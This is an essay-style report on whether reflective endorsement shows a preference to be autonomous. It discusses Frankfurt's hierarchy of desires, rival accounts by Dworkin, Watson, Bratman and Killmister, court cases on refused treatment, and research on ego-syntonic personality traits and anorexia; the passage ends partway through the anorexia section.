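# Reflective endorsement as a test of autonomous and harmful preferences

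## What does it mean to endorse a preference on reflection?

Reflective endorsement means standing by a desire or value after considering whether to be guided by it. Since the 1970s philosophers have used the idea to distinguish motives that are a person's own from those that merely move the person to act. The idea is tested most when people want things that hurt them. Some of these people would be glad to lose the desire. Others stand by it after thinking it over, and families, doctors and governments usually feel less free to interfere with them.

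In *Re MB* (1997), the England and Wales Court of Appeal considered the case of Miss MB, who was due to give birth to a child lying feet first in the womb. Her doctors put the risk to the child at 50% and advised a caesarean. She signed the consent form more than once, but she was terrified of needles. Her general practitioner reported that she would happily have the operation if she neither saw nor felt the needle. The anaesthetist offered a mask for the first stage, but on the operating table she saw the mask and pushed it away. The court held that panic had left her temporarily unable to decide, so the doctors could lawfully go ahead. They did not have to use force, because she signed again the next morning and co-operated.

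The second woman was a Jehovah's Witness in Spain. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), in 2017 she registered a written refusal of any blood transfusion, even if her life was in danger, but accepted any treatment that did not use blood. A year later she went into hospital with serious internal bleeding and signed another refusal. A duty judge, who had been wrongly told that she had refused all treatment and had done so only verbally, authorised whatever treatment would save her life. The hospital gave her blood without telling her about the judge's decision. She survived, and the Court held unanimously that the way Spain had reached that decision did not sufficiently respect her autonomy.

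Miss MB and Ms Pindo Mulla both wanted the outcome their doctors wanted. Miss MB refused a step towards an operation she had asked for, and she seems not to have wanted her refusal to prevent it. Ms Pindo Mulla refused because of her religion, and she had put her refusal in writing while she was well enough to think about it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the idea that decisions deserve protection when they are rooted in a person's values, and less protection when they conflict with those values, comes from the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin.

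But neither court made endorsement the test. The Court of Appeal held that a competent patient may refuse treatment "for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all". It ruled against Miss MB because she could not weigh the information when she panicked. Under that rule, a woman who disowned her fear but could still weigh it against the risk to her child would have kept her right to refuse.

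### Desires about desires

Frankfurt supplied the vocabulary in a 1971 paper. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a desire to smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. In the Pomona College teaching notes on the paper, for example, a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt called a second-order desire a second-order volition when it is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves a person to act. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. A doctor might want to feel a patient's craving for a drug in order to understand it, without wanting to act on it.

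The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that "identifying with" a desire can mean either acknowledging it as part of oneself or approving of it. Acknowledgement is not enough for autonomy, since people can acknowledge an addiction as theirs without becoming any more self-governing. Requiring approval may be too strict, because most people do not fully approve of some traits that are plainly theirs and for which others rightly hold them responsible. In this report, a person endorses a desire when they approve of it in a practical sense, meaning that they are willing to let it guide them.

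### Autonomy and paternalism

Autonomy is governing oneself by motives that are one's own. Accounts of it usually include two kinds of conditions. Competence conditions require a person to be capable of rational thought and self-control, and free from serious self-deception and disabling illness. Authenticity conditions concern the relation between the person and the motive, and most theorists place endorsement among them.

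Miss MB lacked competence on the operating table. *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* (Ahlin, 2017) presents a hypothetical case in which only authenticity is in doubt. Anna, a young ballet dancer who loves dancing more than anything else, has injured her leg and needs minor surgery to avoid the risk of an amputation that would end her career. She understands this, reasons well, has no disorder and is under no pressure from anyone, but she refuses the surgery. Her doctor finds her competent but still suspects that the refusal is not really hers.

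A person can also be autonomous in some desires and not in others. An addicted smoker may run every other part of their life but have no control over their smoking. The test of endorsement is therefore meant to identify individual preferences that are autonomous, meaning that they are the person's own in the sense autonomy requires, whatever their effects.

Paternalism is overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. Weak paternalists interfere only with means that defeat the person's ends, for instance by making someone who prefers safety to convenience wear a seatbelt. Strong paternalists also interfere with ends they think mistaken, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if the motorcyclist prefers the wind in their hair to safety.

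A weak paternalist could let the doctors give Miss MB her injection, since her refusal was defeating her own purpose. The same reasoning doesn't justify giving Ms Pindo Mulla the transfusion, because although she also wanted to be cured, she had put her faith above her cure. So even a weak paternalist has to know which of a person's ends the person puts first, and the obvious evidence is what the person endorses on reflection.

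### Three questions

People use the test of endorsement to answer three questions, often without separating them. Is the preference the person's own? Must others respect it? Is it good, or at least harmless?

A preference can be a person's own without others having to respect it. The European Court made the state's duty to stay out of medical choices depend on there being no need to protect third parties, and noted that Ms Pindo Mulla's refusal put nobody else at direct risk. The refusal could have been just as much her own if it had endangered others.

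A choice can also deserve respect when it has little connection to a person's deeper values. White (2017), in *The Need for Authenticity-Based Autonomy in Medical Ethics*, observes that philosophers of autonomy have mostly asked when a desire is one's own, while medical ethicists have asked which choices doctors may not override. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp rejected authenticity as a condition for protecting choices from being overridden. People choose sandwiches and washing powder without consulting their deepest values, and sometimes act out of character on purpose, and nobody may overrule them for it. White accepts this for everyday choices but wants to require authenticity for high-stakes decisions. Doctors tend to question a patient's competence when the patient disagrees with them, and White argues that checking the decision against the patient's own lasting values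 keeps doctors from judging it by theirs. That is a good reason to consult endorsement in a dispute, but it doesn't show that every claim to respect depends on endorsement.

Whether a preference is a person's own is even less closely tied to whether it is good. The political theorist Lucas Swaine argues that, on most accounts of personal autonomy, a person can do morally heinous things with full autonomy. He proposes replacing the notion with "ethical autonomy", which includes moral character. A harmless preference can also fail to be a person's own. If a hypnotist gave someone a taste for evening walks, the taste would be harmless but, on many accounts, not that person's own.

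Arguments about public policy also conflate the questions. Campaigners for higher cigarette taxes and fewer places to smoke often argue that about 70% of smokers want to quit, so restrictions help them do what they already want to do. *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking* disputes the figure, which seems to rest on single questions, often yes-or-no, or on counting lukewarm replies as a desire to quit. In Norway's national surveys, just over 40% of smokers call themselves very or fairly interested in quitting, according to *Indexing Quit-Smoking Interest among Norwegian Smokers 2019-2021*. Whatever the right number, the argument applies only to smokers who reject their habit, and restricting the others for their own good needs a different defence.

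Sorting preferences by endorsement and by harm gives four kinds.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorsed** | A smoker enjoys cigarettes, knows the risks and means to carry on. | A gardener loves gardening and is glad to. |
| **Rejected** | A smoker craves cigarettes and wishes the craving would go. | A viewer loves soap operas and wishes for more serious tastes. |

Reflective endorsement does not reliably distinguish harmless preferences from harmful ones. The test seems to work for the gardener, who endorses a harmless preference, and for the reluctant smoker, who rejects a harmful one. But the contented smoker endorses a harmful preference, and the embarrassed viewer rejects a harmless one.

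*Neural Responses to Smoking Stimuli Are Influenced by Smokers' Attitudes* studied both kinds of smoker, comparing 15 "consonant" smokers, who were at ease with their habit, with 14 "dissonant" ones, who were not. The consonant group smoked about 17 cigarettes a day and the dissonant group about 19, and their dependence scores were similar, but their average satisfaction ratings were 7.2 and 2.6. The gap in satisfaction is expected because the researchers grouped people by attitude, and a study of 29 people could easily have missed a modest difference in consumption. Still, the amount people smoked did not show who endorsed smoking. Other people have more serious conflicts than the embarrassed viewer's. *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* reviews a diagnosis in the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases for people who wished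 their sexual orientation were different.

### The test as a schema

Most versions of the test share one form:

> A preference is autonomous if and only if the person endorses it under conditions C.

The phrase "if and only if" contains two claims. The first is that endorsement under C is enough to make a preference the person's own. The usual counterexample is again the hypnotist, who could plant the approval along with the desire. The second is that no preference is the person's own without such endorsement. The philosopher Sarah Buss objects that acts done on a whim often express people's deepest cares better than acts they have examined. A defender can soften the second claim by counting what people would endorse if they considered the matter, so that they don't have to deliberate about every choice.

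That repair already changes C, and C is where theories of autonomy differ most. Anna's refusal shows how much hangs on it.

If C concerns only what the actual person thinks now, Anna's refusal is hers as long as she considers it and stands by it. Other theorists ask what an idealised version of the person would think. Ahlin quotes the philosopher Niklas Juth, for whom an authentic desire is one the person would be inclined to approve of on learning why they have it. Anna might disown her refusal if she learned what led to it. But the more informed and reasonable the imagined Anna becomes, the less obvious it is that her judgement should bind the real Anna.

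C may also specify how people reflect. Many accounts call for critical scrutiny, in which people test their desires for consistency and check the beliefs behind them. Critics reply that this portrays the autonomous person as a cold calculator and leaves out the feelings through which people care about anything. John Christman, another theorist of autonomy, asks in later work whether a trait fits into an acceptable story of the person's life. By that standard, Anna's refusal seems foreign to her, since she has given up friendships and moved across the country to dance.

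Or C may concern how the preference was formed. Jon Elster, a social theorist, counts desires as autonomous when people have deliberately chosen, acquired or modified them, and as suspect when they were shaped by causes people were unaware of. Anna's doctor would then have to find out what led to the refusal, which the bedside conversation may not reveal.

All these accounts are procedural, meaning that autonomy depends on how a preference is formed or reviewed, not on what it is for. Substantive accounts let C include conditions on the preference's content, or on the person's self-regard or social position. Reath (1998) describes one such approach in *Autonomy, ethical*, on which values that are clearly detrimental to the person's fulfilment, or morally flawed, can indicate a lack of autonomy. Writers who worry about preferences formed under oppression often favour substantive accounts.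 But if C excludes harmful preferences from the start, the test can no longer give independent evidence about harm. The contented smoker is then excluded from the table by definition, not because of anything learned about smoking through reflection.

Ahlin doubts that anyone could apply the procedural versions reliably. An idealised endorsement is hypothetical, so nobody can observe it, and a doctor could confirm an actual one only by verifying what is going on in the patient's mind. This is a reason not to use authenticity to overrule patients like Anna. It does not refute the schema as an account of what autonomy is, since a preference can be someone's own even if nobody can prove it.

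### Felt fit and considered judgement

Psychiatrists use a similar-looking pair of terms from psychoanalysis. A symptom, desire or value is ego-syntonic when the person experiences it as fitting their self-image and goals, and ego-dystonic when they experience it as alien to, or in conflict with, that self-image and those goals.

The clinical and philosophical vocabularies match most closely when a person rejects a thought or desire. Denys (2011), in *Obsessionality & compulsivity*, describes a young mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder who cannot stop thinking about strangling her baby daughter. The thought horrifies her, she fights it, and she does not want it to guide her. It is ego-dystonic, and she also rejects it on reflection.

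Ego-syntonic states match endorsement much less well. Denys points out that a self-image can be false and can change with circumstances, so a desire may fit a mistaken self-image. The absence of conflict also does not show that a person has reflected. Denys argues that people with a delusion cannot step back and examine it, and that strictly speaking the delusion is neither ego-syntonic nor ego-dystonic. Even when a desire fits an accurate self-image, the person may not endorse it. A man may find his quick temper in character and still think he ought not to act on it. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, people with anorexia described an illness that seemed to serve values such as control while taking them further from those values.

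A person can also endorse a desire on reflection long before it feels like her own. Someone who grew up deferring to others may decide, after long thought, to start asking for what she wants, and for months every request may feel as if someone else were making it.

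## How do second-order desires make a preference one's own?

A desire can feel foreign and still be one's own, so a theory of ownership needs a criterion other than whether a desire feels like one's own. Frankfurt looked for one in how a person's desires relate to one another. His 1971 paper, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), was about free will and what makes someone a person. Theorists of autonomy adopted his account, and many versions of the endorsement test are based on it.

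### The structure of a will

People have many first-order desires at once. Frankfurt includes desires that are faint, that conflict with each other, and even that people sincerely deny having. He reserves the word "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, or would move them if they acted. If a student firmly intends to revise but spends the evening watching television, her will that evening is the desire to watch television.

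Someone who forms a second-order volition wants a particular first-order desire to be their will. In Frankfurt's 1971 paper, for example, a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. He must already have some desire to concentrate, or he would have no such desire to favour. By contrast, a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug only out of curiosity need not want the drug at all. In forming a second-order volition, a person therefore favours one of the desires they already have. Frankfurt calls this identifying with the desire, which makes it more truly the person's own and withdraws them from its rival.

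Frankfurt calls an agent with no second-order volitions a wanton. All animals and very small children are wantons in his sense, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can plan carefully how to get what it wants, but it has no view about which of its desires should move it to act. That is why Frankfurt locates personhood in the will rather than in reason, although he thinks only a rational creature could form second-order volitions.

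### Three addicts

Frankfurt then imagines three drug addicts with the same physiological condition. Each of them will inevitably take the drug.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. He tries everything he can think of to resist the craving, but he fails every time. The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. He may go to some trouble to obtain the drug without ever considering whether he wants to be moved by this craving. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade.

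| | Is the craving his own? | Is his will free? | Does he take the drug of his own free will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unwilling addict** | No | No | No, he takes it against his will |
| **Wanton addict** | The question does not arise | No | Neither of his own free will nor against it |
| **Willing addict** | Yes | No | Yes |

The willing addict can lack a free will and still act of his own free will, because these are different conditions. His will is not free because the craving would have moved him even if he had wanted it not to. He takes the drug of his own free will because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. In Frankfurt's view, the craving has two sufficient sources, the addiction and the addict's own wish, and the wish is enough to make him morally responsible and to make the craving his own.

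So the only addict whose craving is his own is the one who is content with it. Frankfurt was aware of this, and explains in a footnote that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance. People may form them on any basis or on none, and may be "capricious and irresponsible" in doing so. Frankfurt (2005) still held this view more than thirty years later in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*. On this view, a person can freely will a desire whatever it is for, even without caring about it. His example is an idle wish to flick away a crumb.

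Frankfurt never meant his test to detect harm, so it is no objection that a self-destructive desire can pass it. For the same reason, his account doesn't support treating identification with a preference as evidence that the preference is harmless.

### Dworkin's extra condition

Gerald Dworkin accepted the hierarchy but thought identification was not enough for autonomy. He also required procedural independence, meaning that nobody has subverted the reflection that led the person to identify with the desire. Suppose a dealer secretly hypnotised the willing addict into being delighted with his craving. For Frankfurt, what counts is the person's present effort to manage himself, "and not the story of how we came to be" in that situation. Dworkin would deny that the hypnotised addict is autonomous, although his desires have the same structure as those of a willing addict who was not hypnotised.

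Dworkin's condition is hard to spell out because he needs a way to tell influences that improve reflection from those that subvert it. Parents, teachers and friends all influence how people reflect, often for the better. Later theorists such as John Christman and Alfred Mele tried to draw the distinction by adding conditions on a desire's history.

Procedural independence puts no limit on what people may want. A novice who vows lifelong obedience to an abbot after careful thought can satisfy it. Some critics find this too permissive and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, also require "substantive independence", meaning freedom from other people's constraint in forming one's desires and plans. With this requirement, autonomy is no longer neutral between ways of life, because the novice is not autonomous however freely she chose.

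### Watson's alternative

Watson thought that Frankfurt had started in the wrong place. In his 1975 essay "Free Agency", he distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. In his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Both want to do something they see no value in at all, not even a little value that other considerations outweigh. More often people do value what they want, but want it more strongly than its value warrants.

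Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that they would, when calm and not deceiving themselves, put forward as defining a good and defensible life. These values combine with factual beliefs to produce judgements about what to do, and Watson calls all of this together the valuational system. The motivational system is whatever moves the person to act. On this view, people act freely to the extent that their valuational system determines their motivational system. A kleptomaniac is unfree because the desire to steal operates independently of what they think is worth doing.

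Watson does not count everything that sounds like a value as one. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may go on recoiling from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying married. The recoil comes with moral language and guilt, but it is left over from their upbringing and doesn't express their present judgement, so Watson can side with the person against their conscience. For Frankfurt, whether the recoil is the person's own would depend on which desire they wanted to act on, and someone with an overbearing conscience might well want to act on the one their judgement rejects.

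The two philosophers also disagree about how people deliberate. Watson thinks people mostly ask which course of action is most worth taking, and seldom ask which of their desires they would like to be moved by. A smoker who decides that quitting is best will naturally want the desire to quit to prevail, but this second-order volition follows from the judgement about quitting and adds no authority of its own.

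Watson's account is no better than Frankfurt's at detecting harm. If the willing addict coolly judges that a life on the drug is a good one, then his craving matches his values, however mistaken they are. The account also seems too narrow, since people can apparently act freely without doing what they value most. Someone may stay at a party until four in the morning and fully endorse the decision, while thinking that an early night would have been better. It would be odd to say that the desire to stay wasn't theirs.

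### What endorses the endorser?

If a first-order desire becomes a person's own only when a second-order desire endorses it, the second-order desire seems to need endorsement too. Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about their second-order desires. A smoker might want the desire to quit to win, yet not care whether that second-order desire prevails. A third-order desire would settle the matter only if a fourth-order desire endorsed it, and so on.

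Frankfurt anticipated this problem. In the 1971 paper he remarked that common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep most people from forming desires of ever higher orders. He also claimed that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, no further question remains, because the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Watson found this arbitrary, because a person can refuse to consider more questions about a desire without thereby giving it any special standing. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also finds the solution "makeshift".

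Frankfurt tried again in 1987 with an analogy from arithmetic, which *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) describes. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the total forever, but they have a good reason to stop once their results agree and they expect another check to agree too. Likewise, a person can stop evaluating their desires once they find no conflict or doubt among them. Frankfurt calls such a person wholehearted.

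This is a fair answer to the charge that any stopping point is arbitrary, but it does less to show that what the person has arrived at deserves any authority. Agreement between repeated sums is useful because there is a correct total and repeated checks are a fairly reliable way to find it, though someone who forgets to carry the same digit each time will keep getting the same wrong answer. If there is no correct answer about what to want, then harmony between a person's first-order and second-order desires does not show that those desires have authority.

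In 1992 Frankfurt explained wholeheartedness in terms of satisfaction. Satisfaction with a desire, as Peeters quotes him, is a state marked only by "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". A smoker who has no inclination to change the wish to quit is satisfied with it, and does not need a third-order desire in favour of it. Satisfaction ends the regress because it is not a further attitude that the person must endorse.

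But the philosophers Michael Bratman and David Velleman both pointed out that depression or ennui could also leave someone with no inclination to change her desires. A depressed woman might have no impulse to revise any of her desires because she no longer has the energy to care about them. She would then count as satisfied, and the desires would count as hers, although she has hardly taken a stand on them. Peeters adds that satisfaction fits badly with Frankfurt's own insistence that persons are active towards their desires.

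Velleman also objected to Frankfurt's account of wholeheartedness, using the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman argued that the Rat Man became ill from trying to cut himself off from one of his own emotions, which is something like Frankfurt's remedy for ambivalence, and not from the ambivalence itself. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas someone who rejects a desire in his sense must know it is there. That answers the comparison with repression, but it doesn't show that ambivalent people fail to own what they feel. A woman who looks after her ailing father may be devoted to him and resent him for years, and both feelings seem to be hers even though she is not wholehearted.

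The philosopher T. M. Scanlon noticed a shift in Frankfurt's articles that helps explain the trouble. The early articles are about when a desire belongs to a person, which is a precondition for moral appraisal, while the later ones are increasingly about an ideal of psychic health. Wholeheartedness is more plausible as part of that ideal than as a condition for a desire to be one's own.

A procedural account can also stop the regress, without relying on harmony. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts the "structural" answers of Frankfurt and Bratman with the "procedural" ones of Dworkin, Christman and Mele. On a procedural view, the second-order attitude needs no third-order endorsement, because it qualifies by the way the person arrived at it. For procedural independence to stop the regress, however, someone must be able to say what counts as subverting a person's reflection without appealing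 to what the person would endorse.

### Why should a higher desire speak for the person?

Even if the regress can be stopped, a more basic worry is that second-order desires are still desires, and it isn't obvious why they should have an authority that first-order ones lack. For Watson, adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". A man's wish to be rid of his love of pop music might be just snobbery. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point out that people's reflective judgements are often rationalisations, and that oppression or manipulation can taint them as much as ordinary desires. The Deferential Wife, a much-discussed character who puts her husband's wishes before her own, may approve of her deference because of the same training that produced it.

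Being satisfied with a desire is not enough to make it one's own. A snob may be entirely satisfied with his snobbery, and a wish can be shallow even when no other desire opposes it.

Watson's appeal to values does better, because people who judge that something is worth doing take themselves to have reasons for it and can defend or revise the judgement, whereas nobody has to defend a craving that way. Watson adds that people cannot step back from all their values at once, because they would have nothing left to judge from. This gives the valuational system as a whole a good claim to be the person's point of view. The argument doesn't extend to any single value, since people can always question one value from the standpoint of the others. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson objects to Frankfurt that the indoctrinated citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have all the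 second-order volitions they need, but he admits in a footnote that the point applies equally to his own essay.

Bratman looked for something between bare desires and value judgements that could make a desire a person's own. As Sayre-McCord and Smith describe his proposal in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, a desire is a person's own when the person has a higher-order intention or policy of treating it as providing reasons. A woman whose policy is to give weight to her desire to paint might keep her Sundays free, turn down overtime and choose a flat with good light. The policy connects what she does this week with what she planned last year, which a passing wish to be more artistic would not do. Bratman thinks policies can determine which desires are a person's own because they organise people's lives over time in this way.

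This answers the authority objection without requiring the woman to think painting is better than anything else she might have done. It also helps with the regress, because the policy's authority comes from its role in her life and not from a higher policy.

Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that the middle position is stable. If the woman could have the policy while believing that her desire to paint gives her no reason to do anything, she would only be acting as if it did, and it is hard to see why a pretence should make the desire her own. If she could not, then having the policy already involves judging that the desire provides reasons, and Bratman's view is close to Watson's. Bratman could reply that people often commit themselves before they have made up their minds. Someone may choose between two careers without judging either one better, and the commitment is still theirs. This reply works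 when a person's judgement does not settle the matter, but not when it goes against the policy.

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, gives reflection even more authority by making it the source of obligation. Bratman makes the more modest claim that policies can show where a person stands, even when that position is foolish. For example, a man who has organised his whole life around gambling has such a policy, and it may ruin him.

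### Acknowledging, approving and accepting

None of this settles what it is to identify with a desire, when acknowledging it seems too little and approving of it too much.

Frankfurt later held that to identify with a desire is to accept it. Acceptance in this sense doesn't imply approving of the desire or thinking it important, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. In the 2004 lectures that became *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt describes people who consent to being influenced by what they find in themselves, whether "with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation". Accepting a desire means giving it some place among one's priorities, perhaps a very low one, while rejecting it means giving it none.

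Frankfurt illustrates rejection with a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. The father acknowledges the desire, and it horrifies him. Frankfurt denies that it gives him even a weak reason to act that his love outweighs. He holds that a desire by itself gives a person no reason. "What it gives him is a problem", which is whether to accept or reject it. Accepting a desire therefore takes more than acknowledging it, but it doesn't require approval, since a man can let his laziness count when he plans his weekend without thinking well of it.

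This largely removes the ambiguity, but resignation raises another problem. Suppose the unwilling addict fights his craving for fifteen years, then gives up hope of stopping and arranges his days around the drug. In 1971 Frankfurt would have said that the craving was not his own so long as he wanted not to act on it. If resignation is a form of acceptance, the craving may have become his own through exhaustion. Frankfurt could insist that the addict has only stopped resisting and has not consented. But then he has to explain what consent involves beyond an end to the struggle, and the natural candidate is approval, which he was trying to do without. Anyone who asks people whether they accept a harmful desire needs to know whether "yes" means that they consent to it or only that they have stopped resisting it.

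Sayre-McCord and Smith distinguish two senses of "own". An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to get drunk not to move her, yet the desire may be so central to who she is that it would be disingenuous to disown it. She does not willingly own the desire, but other people would be right to identify her with it. They argue that an attitude belongs to a person in this second, descriptive sense when it is stable under new experience, information and reflection. For example, a mother who will go on believing that her son is a responsible supermarket employee whatever the evidence has an irrational belief that is still very much her own. They distinguish both senses from what makes a person autonomous. So even if someone is right to say of a desire "that's just who I am", they may or may not be governing themselves when they act on it.

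### Two endorsements in one person

Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman disagree about what endorsement is, but each treats it as a single thing. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that there are two kinds of endorsement and that people can give one while withholding the other.

The puzzle takes its name from the neurotic characters Allen plays in his films. They know that their anxieties and desires have no justification, but they live by them anyway because they see being neurotic as part of who they are. Most of Killmister's own examples are minor, such as a phobia of karaoke or a desire for a mass-produced cake that one finds disgusting. In more serious examples, people wreck their careers or relationships, know that they have a desire to do so, consider it unreasonable, and still regard it as their reason for acting.

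Such people want the desire to move them, so on Frankfurt's early view they are acting freely. They treat it as a reason, so they also meet Bratman's condition. But they also criticize the desire by their own standards, and an account based on alienation might conclude that they are not autonomous at all. Killmister thinks both verdicts overlook their ambivalence.

The proposed solution is to ask both whether the person finds the desire reasonable and whether they take it to justify acting on it. Finding a desire reasonable means not judging it irrational, unfitting or morally inappropriate by one's own standards. Someone who is afraid of flying may think the fear silly, because she knows that driving is more dangerous, and still count it as a reason to go by car. Bratman would not say that she endorses the fear if she is merely avoiding an unpleasant experience, but he would have to say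 so if she thinks that ignoring her strong emotions would be untrue to herself.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict could answer the two questions in different ways. One such addict finds the drug desirable and thinks the craving reasonable enough, but believes that health, work and family matter much more. Another sees no merit in the craving and also rejects it as a reason to act. Killmister calls the second "doubly unwilling" and argues that this addict is less autonomous than the first when both take the drug. A third might think the craving unreasonable but embrace it as a reason, like the characters in the films.

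People can stay afraid of something after they see that there is nothing to be afraid of, so the conflict may not resolve itself. Killmister illustrates this with a case of disgust, a museum exhibit in which visitors drink from a fountain built into a clean, unused toilet. In video footage of the exhibit, visitors say that there is nothing disgusting about it but still feel disgusted. The footage doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

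In Killmister's view, an unreasonable desire reduces autonomy even if the person never acts on it, because people govern themselves partly by shaping what they feel, and a desire that persists against their own standards is a failure of self-government. This seems too strict. It implies that someone who gave up smoking ten years ago and still resists an occasional craving loses some autonomy by having the craving, although few people govern themselves better. The distinction between the two kinds of endorsement does not depend on this view. It requires only that people can judge a desire unreasonable and still choose to be guided by it.

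Killmister leaves both standards up to the individual. An addict who finds the craving reasonable, takes it as a reason and acts on it for that reason can be fully autonomous. Killmister allows this deliberately, arguing that a theory that ruled out such desires because of their content could not explain what is troubling about forcibly preventing people from satisfying them, since there would be no autonomy to override.

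## Do people with an ego-syntonic disorder endorse it?

Killmister's fully autonomous addict is imaginary, but many psychiatric patients seem to resemble that addict. Psychiatrists call a disorder ego-syntonic when it fits the patient's self-image, and they expect patients with such disorders to resist treatment. If these patients also endorse their disorders on reflection, many procedural accounts imply that some very dangerous preferences are autonomous.

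### From Freud to the clinic

Sigmund Freud introduced the idea of ego-syntonic and ego-dystonic instincts in 1914, in *On Narcissism*, using German words such as *ichgerecht*, roughly "in keeping with the ego". The English terms come from translations of the early 1920s. Freud thought people inevitably repressed sexual instincts that clashed with the ego, so a person could have an ego-dystonic instinct without knowing it. Clinicians today use "ego-dystonic" in almost the opposite way, for symptoms that patients notice and complain about.

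The psychoanalyst Anna Freud applied the terms to defences, the habits of mind that protect people from distress. She observed that ego-syntonic defences are harder to expose than ego-dystonic impulses, because people take them for granted. Being ego-syntonic in this sense is nearly the opposite of being endorsed, because people can't reflect on and endorse a habit they have never noticed.

The standard modern illustration contrasts two disorders with similar names. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have thoughts and compulsions that they do not want and that often go against everything they value, as with the young mother in Denys's example. A man with this disorder might check his front door twenty times and hate doing it. *Becoming more oneself?*, which examines treatment with electrodes implanted in the brain, notes that these patients want to change how they think, feel and behave.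 People with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder are preoccupied with order, perfection and control, and they generally consider this reasonable or even desirable. A man with this disorder might spend his weekends correcting his colleagues' spreadsheets and expect them to be grateful.

However, a diagnosis is only a rough guide to what a particular patient thinks of their condition. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, point out that a successful academic might value being obsessive about the details of their work, while a compulsive hand-washer may be desperate to stop.

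### Do people like their personality-disorder traits?

Psychiatrists have traditionally regarded personality disorders as ego-syntonic. In *Is Personality Pathology Ego-Syntonic?*, Sharpe (2022) argues that this view, which few researchers had tested, has encouraged clinicians to think of patients with these disorders as unwilling to change.

In *Personality disorder traits* (2018), 328 people reported how strongly they had certain maladaptive traits, how likeable they found them, how many problems the traits caused and how much of each they would like to have. Even the people with the highest scores typically rated their own traits below the midpoint of the likeability scale, so they tolerated the traits without liking them. They also thought the traits caused them problems and wanted less of them. The traditional view does seem to get some support from the finding that people with more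 of a trait tended to like it more, with a typical correlation of 0.37 according to Sharpe.

That study did not specify whose traits people were judging, and an anxious person might enjoy the company of other anxious people while wishing to be calmer. Sharpe, Sleep and colleagues (2023) therefore asked 401 members of the public about traits in themselves as well as in others. The results were similar. For most of the traits, people who scored high on one disliked it, but less than everyone else did. The researchers conclude that being ego-syntonic is a matter of degree.

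People are also more likely to want to change some traits than others. Sharpe describes a 2022 study by Chelsea Sleep and colleagues that counted people as wanting to change a trait if their actual and desired levels were at least 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. By that measure, 47% wanted to change their negative affect, the tendency to feel anxious or low, but only 9% wanted to change their antagonism, which includes manipulativeness and grandiosity. Of those 9%, nearly a quarter wanted to be *more* antagonistic. Many participants presumably had too little antagonism to worry about, so the 9% doesn't show that nearly all antagonistic people are content. But antagonistic people tended to report that the trait brought them benefits, for instance at work, and some may well endorse it.

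A trait can also fit someone's self-image without their liking it. In *Reconsidering the Ego-Syntonicity of Personality Disorder Traits*, Hart, Breeden and colleagues asked 343 people, not selected for any clinical diagnosis, to imagine a study in which they would benefit either from seeming disturbed or from seeming healthy. People with more of a trait showed more of it in both situations, even when this put them at a disadvantage. They may have been staying true to their self-image, or just being honest. In a 2026 paper, Hart and other colleagues found that people high in these traits admit that their lives are impaired and want to change, but they want to change less than their reported impairment would suggest. This pattern was unclear when the researchers asked about the problems caused by each trait separately.

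The traditional view is therefore too simple, at least for the general population. Most people with these traits disapprove of them, although less strongly than outsiders do, and perhaps not strongly enough to seek help.

### Valuing what anorexia does

Anorexia nervosa is a more serious test, because it can kill and many patients defend it. *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017) reports that patients rarely seek treatment on their own initiative. Between 20% and 51% of inpatients and between 23% and 73% of outpatients leave treatment early.

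Researchers who call anorexia ego-syntonic don't all mean the same thing. Gregertsen and her colleagues mean that patients value the disorder. *Externalizing your eating disorder* (Voswinkel, Rijkers and colleagues, 2021) uses the term to mean that patients see the disorder as part of their true self and not as an illness. A patient can value the calm that anorexia gives her without seeing the disorder as part of herself, or see it as part of herself and wish it weren't. Neither valuing the disorder nor identifying with it amounts to endorsing it on reflection.

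Most early research concerned what patients value. Lucy Serpell and colleagues (1999) analysed letters that 18 patients had each written to their anorexia during therapy, one addressing it as a friend and one as an enemy. In the friendly letters, patients credited the illness with giving them safety and structure, keeping painful feelings away and making them feel skilled or special. In the hostile letters, they wrote that it had tricked them with false promises, made them lose friends and career prospects, and wasted their lives. Some who were grateful for fewer painful feelings also complained that the illness had stifled their emotions.

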